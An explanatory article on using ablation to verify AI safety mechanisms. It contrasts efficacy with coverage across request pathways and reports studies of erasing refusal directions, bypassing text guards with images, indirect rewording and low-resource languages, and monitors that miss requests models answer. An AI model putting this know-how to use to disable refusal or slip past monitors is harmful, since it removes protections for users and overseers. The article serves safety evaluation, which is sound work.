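# Whole-mechanism and per-pathway ablation in verifying AI safety mechanisms

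## What is switched off and what counts as a harmful pathway

In ablation, an experimenter disables part of an AI system and measures how the system's behaviour changes, to find out what that part does. In AI safety research, the part is often a safety mechanism, meaning any part of the system meant to prevent harmful output. In whole-mechanism ablation, the experimenter turns the safety mechanism off entirely and compares the system's behaviour with it on and off. Per-pathway ablation is used to study separate routes to harmful output, and the term covers two quite different experiments.

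*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studies open chat models that decline harmful requests. One of them, from Meta's Llama 3 family, refused to write a defamatory article about a US president's supposed drug habit, but wrote it after the researchers erased one signal from the model's internal activity. Refusals also dropped sharply across a wider set of harmful instructions.

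This experiment shows that something inside the model was producing refusals and that the researchers found a way to stop it. A reviewer who has to approve such a model cannot conclude from this that refusal was protecting it against every kind of harmful request, because the experiment provides no evidence about kinds of request that nobody tried. The intact model may also have been answering some harmful requests already. The collapse in refusals does not rule this out, because a request that gets a harmful answer both before and after the ablation adds nothing to the measured change.

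### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by repeating this, one token at a time. Nearly all current chat assistants are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what each layer does to the vectors.

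Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector for one word can reflect the words before it. Feed-forward networks, made up of simple units called neurons, then transform the vector at each position separately. These networks contain about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers from other fields.

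Neither kind of component replaces the vector it works on. Each one computes something and adds the result back in. If xᵢ is the vector at position i when it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer does this:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + FeedForward(x′ᵢ)

These additions accumulate in a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything earlier components have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

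This additive structure makes ablation practical. An experimenter can remove one component's term from the sum and let the rest of the model run, although it takes some care to avoid distorting the remaining computation. The structure also creates a difficulty, since a later component may be able to get the same information from more than one earlier source.

Heads, neurons and layers are the components that a transformer's architecture supplies, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide along those lines. A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, and one representation can spread over several heads or layers. Disabling a head can therefore remove unrelated functions while leaving part of the targeted one intact.

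### The mechanisms that can be switched off

Learned refusal is the mechanism in the opening case. Chat models acquire it in fine-tuning, when developers train an already trained model on further data. Developers don't write a refusal rule into the model, so an experimenter who wants to turn refusal off must first find an internal representation of it. The usual candidate is a refusal direction, a vector in the model's activations whose removal reduces refusal and whose addition induces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Ablating "the whole mechanism" then means ablating everything the experimenter has identified, and other parts of refusal may still be active.

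A broader target is the set of weight changes made by safety training, which includes learned refusal and anything else the training altered. Switching it off means restoring the earlier weights, in full or in part. A fair "off" state is hard to find. Arditi and colleagues point out that developers fine-tune chat models both to follow instructions and to be safe. Restoring the weights from before all fine-tuning removes both, and a model that no longer follows instructions may give fewer harmful answers only because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. A copy saved just before the safety training is a better comparison, if the developer kept one and did the two kinds of training in separate stages.

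Developers can also put a separate classifier around the model, a program that blocks traffic it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions from the AI company Anthropic. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the response alone. An exchange classifier evaluates the response together with the prompt as the model produces it. Some of the classifiers are small probes that compute a score from the main model's activations, so they are partly inside the model. Even so, switching off any of these classifiers only lifts the block and leaves the model's weights unchanged, which makes this the easiest mechanism to ablate cleanly.

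Classifiers also have an intended scope. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on a set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If an experimenter switched such a classifier off and tried requests for phishing emails, the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) would probably not change. The classifier would not be at fault, but the developer would have a serious gap in its safeguards if nothing else protected against phishing. Many systems have more than one mechanism, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term defence-in-depth for layering independent safeguards so that others remain if one fails. When a system has several layers, the experimenter needs to state the setting of each one to make clear what "on" and "off" mean.

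Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer reveals, particular knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the model should keep its other capabilities. The edit to the model is itself the safety mechanism, so the "off" state is the model as it was before the edit. There is no separate component that detects dangerous questions and could be switched off.

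The phrase "no longer has, or no longer reveals" covers two very different outcomes. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, classify methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects on behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues for reserving the term for deleting the influence of a specified part of the training data, with success meaning that the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without that part. A model that only withholds an answer does not meet this standard, though it can still do well on many benchmarks. The difference determines what someone judging a safety claim still has to look for, because suppressed knowledge remains in the weights and another question or internal route might bring it out.

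### Request pathways and internal routes

The word "pathway" has two meanings in this work, and people often use it without specifying which.

A request pathway is a class of inputs through which someone could obtain harmful output. The class can be defined by harm category, phrasing, language or the chain of reasoning a request requires. For example, a plainly worded request in English for help with a phishing email belongs to one request pathway, and the same request in Yoruba belongs to another. This distinction matters because a model may have seen thousands of refusals in English during safety training and very few in Yoruba. Describing a request pathway doesn't require looking inside the model, since it concerns only what users send.

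An internal route is a chain of components inside the model through which information reaches the output. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up by participants in the MATS research training programme, gives a rough sketch of one for refusal. In the early and middle layers, the model computes whether it should decline the request. It writes the result to the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread this signal across positions in the text. Later layers read the signal and, if it is strong, produce a refusal. The write-up describes the steps before and after the signal as poorly understood.

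Elhage and colleagues define routes more exactly for small transformers that have attention heads but no feed-forward networks. Because each layer adds to the stream, the model's calculation expands into a sum with one term for each end-to-end path. At every layer, information either goes through one of the heads or continues straight along the stream. A model with L layers of H heads each therefore has (1 + H)^L paths, or about 23 trillion for twelve layers of twelve heads. This count assumes that how much each head draws from each position is fixed, and feed-forward networks do not split up so neatly. Most paths presumably contribute almost nothing to any particular answer, but there are too many to cut one at a time, so experiments on the routes in a real model always test a selection. Researchers usually choose which routes to test by proposing a circuit, a subset of components and connections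 said to carry out the behaviour.

Request pathways do not correspond one-to-one with routes inside the model. Requests in twenty languages might all raise the same refusal signal, in which case erasing one direction would disable refusal for all twenty. The worrying case is a harmful request that does not raise the signal at all. For example, a request for advice on combining two household cleaners may look harmless unless the model infers that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. If the early layers do not make that inference, the later layers have no signal to act on, and the model answers. Erasing the refusal direction changes nothing for this request because the signal was already absent. So even if all refusals pass through a single point, and ablating it has a dramatic effect, harmful requests can still get through without triggering the signal.

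Internal routes can also carry the harmful information itself. In unlearning, the relevant routes are those through which the model could still retrieve information the edit was meant to remove. Cutting one of these routes makes the model safer, but cutting a route that carries the refusal signal makes it less safe.

### Two designs with one name

"Per-pathway ablation" can describe two designs. In one, the experimenter switches off the whole mechanism and reports the outcome separately for each request pathway. In the other, the experimenter disables one internal route or part at a time and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

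| | Whole ablation, reported by request pathway | One internal route disabled at a time |
|---|---|---|
| What goes off | The entire mechanism | One head, layer, direction or chain of components |
| What differs between the reported results | The kind of request | The part disabled |
| What the results can show | Where the mechanism lowers harmful compliance, and how much remains with it on | Which parts the behaviour depends on, and whether it survives the loss of one |
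| What stays unknown | Which parts do the work | How the system treats kinds of request outside the test set |

Confusing parts of the model with request pathways can make a mechanism seem better tested than it is. An engineer might disable each of forty attention heads in turn, find that the model still refuses every time, and report that the mechanism passed "per-pathway" testing. If all the test requests were blunt questions in English, the engineer has tested forty parts of the model but only one request pathway. The result may not even show that those heads are unimportant, since other components can sometimes take over from a missing one. A colleague who tests forty request pathways with the mechanism on and off learns far more about whether users can get harmful output, but could not tell a designer which part to reinforce.

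Combining the designs means testing each request pathway with each internal route disabled. Forty of each would require 1,600 tests, not counting tests that disable two routes together, so in practice people have to decide which of the two questions they most need answered.

### Efficacy and coverage

A safety mechanism has efficacy if the harmful-compliance rate is lower with the mechanism on than with it off. An average over a mixed set of requests is enough to show this. Coverage is a different and stronger property, which requires harmful output to stay below a stated rate on every request pathway while the mechanism is on. It involves no comparison with the mechanism off, and a single pathway at or above that rate is enough to rule it out.

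A hypothetical test set has 90 harmful requests in English and 10 in another language. With the mechanism on, the model gives harmful answers to none of the English requests and 8 of the others, an overall rate of 8 per cent. With the mechanism off, it gives harmful answers to 81 of the English requests and the same 8 of the others, an overall rate of 89 per cent. This rise is strong evidence that the mechanism works, even though it makes no difference to requests in the second language, 80 per cent of which get harmful answers either way.

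A request pathway can also have an acceptable harmful-compliance rate without the mechanism contributing to it. For example, a model may know so little about a subject that its answers are harmless whether the mechanism is on or off. A more knowledgeable successor with the same mechanism might fail on that pathway.

Both properties depend on counting harmful answers, not refusals. Arditi and colleagues scored the two separately. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and they used another model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to classify whether the content was unsafe. A response can avoid every stock phrase and still be nonsense, or it can apologise and then give the instructions anyway. A test that counts only apologies would record the second kind of response as a success for the mechanism.

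## What switching off the whole mechanism proves

Most whole-mechanism ablations produce a single figure, the rise in harmful answers across the entire test set. That figure is a weighted average over request pathways.

Suppose pathway i supplies a share wᵢ of the test requests, so that the shares add up to 1. Its harmful-compliance rate is bᵢ with the mechanism on and aᵢ with the mechanism off. The ablation effect E is

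E = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Coverage, for a threshold τ, is a separate condition on each pathway:

bᵢ < τ for every i

The effect E is a weighted sum over all the pathways, so it can be large without coverage if enough weight falls on pathways where the mechanism makes a difference. If other safeguards keep every rate near zero with the mechanism off, E is close to zero even though the system has coverage.

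### Ten pathways, one of them open

In a hypothetical model with ten pathways, disabling the mechanism raises harmful compliance from 2 to 92 per cent on nine of them. On the tenth, the rise is only from 90 to 92 per cent, because the mechanism hardly ever acts there. The table compares this model with one whose mechanism works equally well on all ten.

| | Tenth pathway, mechanism on | Tenth pathway's share of the test | Average rate, mechanism on | Average rate, mechanism off | Effect |
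|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten covered | 2% | 10% | 2% | 92% | 90 points |
| Tenth open, equal weights | 90% | 10% | 10.8% | 92% | 81.2 points |
| Tenth open, rarely tested | 90% | 1% | 2.88% | 92% | 89.12 points |

When the ten pathways have equal weight, the open one lowers the effect by 8.8 percentage points, to 81.2. Someone who sees only that figure cannot tell that a pathway is open, because a mechanism that let through 10.8 per cent on every pathway would produce the same result. If the open pathway supplies only 1 per cent of the test, it lowers the effect by 0.88 points, which could be mistaken for sampling noise.

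An effect can be large enough to rule out an open pathway, but it has to be almost perfect. No off rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the average rate with the mechanism on is at most 1 − E. Pathway k contributes wₖbₖ to that average, which gives

bₖ ≤ (1 − E) / wₖ

With ten equally weighted pathways and E = 0.812, the right-hand side is 1.88, which is above 1, so the inequality doesn't limit the rate on any pathway. To guarantee a rate below 5 per cent on every pathway, the effect would have to exceed 99.5 percentage points. Real tests are unlikely to show an effect that large, because a model rarely answers every harmful request even with its safeguards off. For a pathway missing from the test set, wₖ is zero, so the effect doesn't limit its rate either.

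Large differences between pathways are common in practice. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that, before any attack, unsafe-response rates ranged from 1.56 per cent for violent crimes to 20.31 per cent for sexual content. Jailbreaks, which rework a prompt to get round a model's safeguards, raised the rate for every type of hazard except sexual content, where it fell to 17.67 per cent. The benchmark attacks models rather than ablating them, but in both cases an average can rise while one of its parts falls.

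Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, that the decision at hand should justify the choice of weights. If the question is how much harmful output ordinary users will receive, weights that match real traffic make sense, and a rare open pathway then counts for little. But an attacker who can choose how to ask will put all the weight on the weakest pathway, so the rate that matters is then the largest bᵢ, which no set of weights fixed in advance will reveal.

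### Four outcomes on one pathway

Without the averaging, each pathway has two rates, and each rate is either acceptable or not. That leaves four possible results.

| Mechanism on | Mechanism off | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | This mechanism protects the pathway |
| Safe | Safe | Something else protects it, or the model lacks the ability to give a harmful answer |
| Harmful | Harmful | The pathway is uncovered |
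| Harmful | Safe | The ablation damaged the model, or the mechanism backfires |

The first three of these come from an experiment by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They placed input classifiers, or guards, in front of models that accept both text and images. They sent 100 harmful requests as typed text and again as plain writing inside an image, without disguising the wording.

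On the image pathway, the model Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the requests when it had no guard. A guard that could read images cut this to 2 per cent, so it protected the pathway. Two guards that read only text left the rate at 59 and 61 per cent, so they did not cover the pathway. With the same two text guards, another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a rate of 4 per cent on images, but its rate without any guard was already only 6 per cent. The text guards blocked none of the 100 requests, so the low rate came from the model's own refusals.

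A model can stay safe with the mechanism on or off because of a setting that nobody thought of as a safeguard. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 70B with a weight edit equivalent to erasing the direction while the model runs. With the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the edit raised harmful compliance on a standard benchmark only from 0 to 4.4 per cent. Without the system prompt, the edited model complied with 62.9 per cent of the harmful requests. An evaluator who ran only the first test might conclude that the direction hardly mattered, when the system prompt, or something connected with it, was making up for its removal.

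The fourth outcome could mean that the mechanism backfires, for instance by making the model explain in detail which dangerous steps it is declining to describe. A more ordinary explanation is that the ablation damaged the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero a tiny share of each model's weights, chosen because they supported harmful answers. When they disabled refusal as well, the models often replied to harmful requests with incoherent text. The researchers intended that impairment, but an ablation that caused it by accident would make a harmful pathway look safe.

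One check is whether the ablated model still does anything. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tests refusal ablation on models that can call software tools, counting unsafe calls across 200 harmful prompts. It also reports how often the model made any call and what share of those calls was unsafe. If the ablated model has simply stopped using its tools, safe calls will become rarer along with unsafe ones.

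An evaluator can find the pathways a safety mechanism doesn't cover by counting the harmful answers each pathway produces while the mechanism is on, so finding them doesn't require ablation. Repeating the test with the whole mechanism off shows which of the other pathways the mechanism protects and which are safe for another reason.

It is easy to credit the wrong component without that run. Zhang and colleagues also counted whether the guard or the model produced each refusal, which was simple to tell because a guard's block replaces the model's answer with a fixed sentence. When the requests were in images, one text guard produced none of the refusals. When they were typed but encoded to hide their meaning, it produced 41 to 45 per cent. Its share reached 99 per cent when the evaluators let it read the plain request behind the encoding, which no guard in actual use could do. A paper might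 report all three results as refusals by "the defended system".

A guard's share of refusals, even when calculated correctly, doesn't measure the effect of switching the guard off. The text guard WildGuard, placed in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, blocked all 100 typed requests, so it produced every refusal. Without a guard, the model gave harmful answers to only 3 of those requests. Switching WildGuard off would therefore raise harmful compliance by 3 percentage points, because the model would have declined nearly everything the guard blocked.

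### Testing only what the model refuses

To measure how far refusals fall, researchers need requests that the intact model refuses. If they collect these by running the model on a large pool and keeping only the requests it declines, the ablation test leaves out most requests on pathways the mechanism doesn't cover, because the model usually answers them.

The ten-pathway example shows the size of the distortion. Suppose each pathway gets 100 requests, and the test discards every request that got a harmful answer with the mechanism on. The nine covered pathways keep 98 requests each and the open one keeps 10, so the open pathway's weight drops from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Harmful compliance with the mechanism on is now necessarily zero. If every discarded request would also have got a harmful answer with the mechanism off, the effect on the remaining 892 requests is 812 / 892,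 or 91.0 points. Without the filter, the effect is 81.2 points, and it would be 90 points for a mechanism with no open pathway.

Published results allow a similar calculation. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts before and after ablating 0.1 per cent of the activations in a model's feed-forward networks. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 78 to 8 per cent. The intact model did not refuse the other 22 prompts, and the 70-point drop carries no information about them. Had the researchers kept only the 78 refused prompts, the rate would have fallen from 100 per cent to about 10, assuming the 8 surviving refusals were among them. That would be a more impressive result from the same model, with the 22 prompts most worth reading left out. (Some of the 22 answers may have been harmless.)

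A benchmark can be limited to prompts that existing models already refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a set of 313 forbidden prompts and states that the latest models from major providers refused all of them. This suits the set's purpose of measuring jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can only be seen to work on a request that the model would otherwise decline. It also makes the set a poor test of coverage, because a low harmful-compliance rate on it shows mainly that a new model resembles the models used to pick the prompts.

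Selecting prompts is appropriate when the goal is to find the mechanism. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) starts from 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and samples 25 answers to each. The researchers wanted clear contrasts from which to extract a representation of refusal, so one of their filters kept a prompt only if at least 80 per cent of its answers were refusals or at least 80 per cent complied. They drew these examples from the three-quarters of the prompts assigned to training and kept the remaining quarter for testing. Ambiguous prompts make it harder to locate a direction, but a coverage test needs them because a safeguard is most likely to be unreliable on such prompts.

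A weaker form of the error arises when a test set contains some answered requests but mostly refused ones. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect, with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, where a request counts as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight tries. Two separate graders both found a harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer form, so the indirect versions were not simply milder questions.

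Llama Guard 3, one of the monitors in the study, flagged 94 per cent of the 647 blunt requests. The model would have answered only 12 of the 647, and the guard caught half of those, so switching it off would lead the model to answer about six more. On the indirect versions, the guard caught about 14 of the 340 requests that the model answered, or 4 per cent. Other monitors did better, but all of them had a higher catch rate on requests that the model refused than on those it answered. Karne therefore argues for judging a monitor on the requests that the model would answer.

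An ablation with the model in place does part of this automatically, because removing a monitor can only change the outcome for requests that the model answers. This does not help if the evaluator has tested only bluntly worded requests. It is safer to choose requests from a description of the harm before running the model, and then keep all of them however the model responds.

### Parts in rows, pathways in columns

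The two designs called "per-pathway ablation" can be combined in one matrix. Each row shows which part of the system is disabled, and each column is a request pathway. The row with nothing disabled gives the bᵢ, and the row with everything disabled gives the aᵢ. The matrix below is for a hypothetical system with learned refusal and a text classifier trained only on weapons. Each cell gives a harmful-compliance rate.

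| Disabled | Indirect questions about weapons | Phishing emails | Requests written in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 3% | 60% |
| Text classifier | 70% | 3% | 60% |
| Learned refusal | 4% | 85% | 62% |
| Both | 88% | 87% | 63% |

The classifier protects the first pathway, refusal protects the second, and neither does much for the third. With the pathways weighted equally, ablating the whole mechanism would show only a rise of 57.7 points, not these differences. The top row alone shows that images are not covered. From the rows below it, a designer can see what would happen if one part failed or an attacker bypassed it.

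The layout comes from the study of brain injuries. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces its logic to the French physician Bouillaud, who argued in 1825 that two activities are separate if injury can disrupt each without the other. If one patient can no longer speak but can still recognise faces, the reason might be that speech is the harder task and any injury of that size would harm it first. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes this explanation much less likely. Neuropsychologists call the pair a double dissociation, and a 1955 paper by Teuber made it the standard evidence that a function is specific to a part of the brain.

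*The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to judging claims about components inside neural networks, extends the idea to a grid that shows how ablating each circuit (row) affects each task (column). If each circuit serves one task, the large effects lie along the diagonal. Large effects across a whole row suggest that the circuit is a shared resource or a bottleneck. Large effects in many cells of a column suggest that the work for that task is spread across circuits. According to the guide, most papers report only the diagonal, which shows how ablating each circuit affects the task it is supposed to perform.

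Orgad and colleagues filled in such a grid for harmful answers in five categories, which were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. They first removed examples that fit more than one category, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. For each row, they found the weights that supported harmful answers in one category, set them to zero, and measured harmful answers in the others. Removing the weights found from malware alone also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pair of categories showed the same effect. Removing these weights makes the model safer, unlike disabling a safeguard, but the rows can be read in the same way, and they suggest that all five categories share components.

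A selective row is harder to interpret than a uniform one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled each transistor in turn on a simulated chip whose workings engineers understand completely, and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest, a few hundred, stopped some games and not others. These transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to use and another did not, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording point out that the pattern would probably not carry over to a fourth game. Similarly, a selective row in a safety matrix may not carry over to a pathway that nobody has tested.

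Double dissociations can also mislead by making tasks that share parts look separate. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines someone who normally stands up and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. An injured right hand ruins the writing but not the picking, which the left hand can do. Injured legs ruin the picking but not the writing, which the person can do from a chair. Each injury ruins only one task because the tasks have different backups. Models can have backups too, so a pathway may normally use a part even if it still works without it.

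Varying the strength of the ablation can produce the same illusion. Bates and colleagues describe two patients who have lost 25 per cent and 70 per cent of the same capacity. If performance on one task falls steadily as capacity falls, while performance on another holds up for a while and then collapses, the patient with the smaller loss can do better on the second task and the patient with the larger loss better on the first. This looks like damage to two separate systems even though there is only one. An evaluator who weakens a refusal signal slightly in one row and strongly in another could get a similar reversal from a single mechanism.

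These objections apply mainly to conclusions about how a system is built. They apply much less to the measurement in a cell, which is the rate of harmful compliance on one pathway with one part disabled. A safety reviewer can act on that rate without settling whether the model contains a separate phishing module. Reviewers should be more careful about assigning each part a function and then assuming it will perform that function on new requests.

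### When everything passes through one gate

The strongest argument for whole ablation rests on the off rates, reported separately for each pathway. If bᵢ is low and aᵢ is high on every tested pathway, nothing outside the disabled mechanism was enough to protect any of them. The larger the rise from bᵢ to aᵢ, the less protection the rest of the system provides. Testing parts one at a time can miss this shared dependence on the mechanism, because disabling a minor part may leave the essential one running. The finding is serious for a reviewer, and mostly bad news, because one successful attack on the mechanism would open every pathway at once.

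There is good evidence that refusal works somewhat like a gate in many models. Arditi and colleagues switched it off in each of 13 open chat models by ablating a single direction. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal and leave the ability to write harmful answers intact, or do the reverse. They also traced refusal to a short run of neighbouring layers, whereas the weights behind harmful answers were spread more widely.

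*The Neuroscience Lens* gives a reason to interpret even whole-mechanism ablation with care. The ablation may remove refusal by damaging something the whole model depends on, just as cutting a factory's power line stops production even though the line doesn't make anything. The usual control is to disable a random set of components of the same size and to test an unrelated ability. Orgad and colleagues ran the random control for their own weights, and it did not reproduce the effect.

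Suppose the single gate is real and the ablation was clean. A small model of the gate shows why coverage still does not follow. Let the system compute a signal for each request and refuse whenever the signal exceeds a threshold. On pathway i, let pᵢ be the share of harmful requests whose signal exceeds it, and let cᵢ be the share to which the model would give a harmful answer if it never refused. If the two are independent, then

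aᵢ = cᵢ

bᵢ = cᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and the ablation effect on the pathway is cᵢpᵢ. In the ten-pathway example, cᵢ is 0.92 throughout, while pᵢ is about 0.98 on nine pathways and 0.02 on the tenth. One gate serves all ten, and removing it brings every pathway to the same 92 per cent, although harmful requests on the tenth almost never trigger it.

Karne's experiment shows how ordinary wording can have this effect. He measured how strongly the model's activations pointed in a direction associated with harm, using harmless requests as the baseline. Requests that the model refused scored 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above the baseline on average, depending on how bluntly he had worded them, while those it answered scored only 1.2 to 1.5. The refusal direction showed the same pattern. For 284 requests, rewording them indirectly lowered the harm score by 2.4 standard deviations, and the model went from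 refusing to answering. The intent had not changed, but the signal had become too weak to trigger a refusal.

A strong signal does not guarantee a refusal either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how eight models respond to harmful requests made in conversation and to requests to act through a software tool. At the same internal reading of harm, the models refused less often in the tool setting. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. The threshold for refusal was higher in the tool setting, so a model could act through a tool at a harm reading that would have made it refuse in conversation.

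These results limit how much work an evaluator can save by knowing where the gate is. The evaluator can read the signal on thousands of new requests without generating and grading any answers, and a low reading is a useful warning. But if the threshold differs between settings, the same reading can mean a refusal in one and a harmful action in another. The evaluator therefore has to calibrate the reading on each pathway against what the intact system does, which means measuring bᵢ there. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly hold that research on refusal directions can suggest which safeguards to test and where they might fail, but cannot certify that a model is safe overall.

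## Listing the pathways and deciding how many tests each needs

A claim of coverage applies to a list of request pathways, so a verifier has to write that list before testing anything. Several groups have published harm categories, which are a natural starting point. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on models, sorts harmful behaviours into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation. MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, uses 12 hazard categories in its AILuminate tests, and *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 44. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) has 314, drawn from eight government frameworks and 16 company policies, and groups them into successively broader levels of 45, 16 and 4 classes.

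A longer list helps if it separates requests that a model treats differently. Xie and colleagues merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and split vague ones such as "Illegal Activities" into narrower ones such as fraud. They then sorted existing prompts into the new categories, reviewed those that didn't fit, and repeated this until four of them agreed the list needed no more changes. According to the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), the current version leaves out "Impersonation" because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less fulfil such requests. Ambiguity is a good reason to drop a category, but a coverage test has to keep requests that models answer, unless the developer has decided to allow them.

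Each test should also belong to exactly one category. MLCommons (2026) requires this in its jailbreak taxonomy so that different testers label the same attack the same way. Without such a rule, one prompt could count as evidence for two pathways.

### Phrasing, language, turns and inference

Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their 440 basic requests in 20 ways: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages other than English. Llama-3-8b complied with 22 per cent of the plain requests. The rate was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in French and Chinese, but 33 points higher in Tamil and 38 in Malayalam. Grouping these languages into a single pathway would have hidden that difference.

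Writing the requests as ASCII codes had the opposite effect on this model. Compliance fell by 20 points, to about 2 per cent, because the model usually failed to understand them. GPT-4o was better at decoding them, and its compliance rose by 12 points. If a weak model does not comply with encoded requests, a verifier therefore cannot assume that a more capable successor won't either.

These models date from 2024, but rewording still affects whether newer models refuse. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) took 97 prompts from the same benchmark, most of which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused, and rewrote them automatically. The rewrites produced 312 apparent switches from refusal to compliance, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT. Some of these may be false alarms, since a rewrite can make a request harmless. In a human check of 150 rewrites, 134 kept the harmful intent.

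Pathways can also differ in their number of conversation turns. AILuminate and the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cover only single-turn conversations, with one message and one reply. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sometimes add a fixed follow-up message, such as a request for more detail, in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They also point out that a filter that reads messages one by one may miss harmful intent that a user spreads over several.

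Finally, a model can recognize some requests as harmful only by working out where they lead, as with the question about combining household cleaners. Timm and colleagues wrote 180 requests that state their harmful purpose and 180 whose harm lies entirely in the technical content. Outside experts reviewed the technical set and often disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with legitimate ones. A verifier may need such experts to decide which indirect requests belong in the test.

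### How the cells multiply

Each combination of category, phrasing, language and so on is a cell in which the mechanism could behave differently. Xie and colleagues apply one rewrite at a time, which gives 44 × 21 = 924 cells with ten prompts each. But a user can write in French and appeal to authority in the same message. Crossing 44 categories with 16 phrasings (plain, six styles, five persuasion techniques and four encodings), six languages, one or several turns, and stated or unstated intent gives 16,896 cells. A few make no sense, such as a Caesar cipher in Chinese. Jailbreak techniques can be combined in even more ways. Timm and colleagues collected 67 and counted more than 100 million valid combinations, of which they ran 1,500.

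Merging cells can save tests, but it loses information. Suppose a verifier treats ten pathways as one and splits 300 tests evenly among them, so that each gets 30. Nine never fail, and the tenth fails 5 per cent of the time. The probability that all 300 tests come back clean is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. If the tenth pathway had received all 300 tests, that probability would be about one in five million. Merging is reasonable when earlier results show that the cells behave alike. Based on the figures for Llama-3-8b, French and Chinese might share a cell, but Tamil would need its own.

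Another way to reduce the number of tests is to test only a random sample of cells. This changes the claim from "every pathway" to "nearly every pathway". Even if 299 randomly chosen cells were all covered, up to about 1 per cent of the 16,896 cells (168) could still be open.

### Sample sizes for one pathway

Let p be the true harmful-compliance rate on a pathway with the mechanism on. If n tests are independent, the probability that none of them fails is

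(1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1 per cent, 100 tests come back clean 37 per cent of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence against a rate of 1 per cent. To rule that rate out at 95 per cent confidence, the verifier needs enough tests to push the probability below 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 per cent this gives 299 tests. The confidence level means that a pathway with a rate of 1 per cent or more would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a pathway that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent, because that chance also depends on how likely the pathway was to be bad before testing.

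Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, n clean tests rule out rates above roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use this approximation, called the rule of three, for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that a trial with no recorded harm does not show that a treatment is harmless. The table uses the exact formula.

| Tests, all clean | Rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Where this number of tests occurs |
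|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% and above | One category of plain prompts in SORRY-Bench |
| 24 | 12% and above | One hazard in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for one system before any attack |
| 299 | 1% and above | The minimum for a 1% threshold |
| 1,000 | 0.3% and above | One AILuminate hazard, if the 12,000 official prompts are split evenly |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above | The minimum for a 0.1% threshold |

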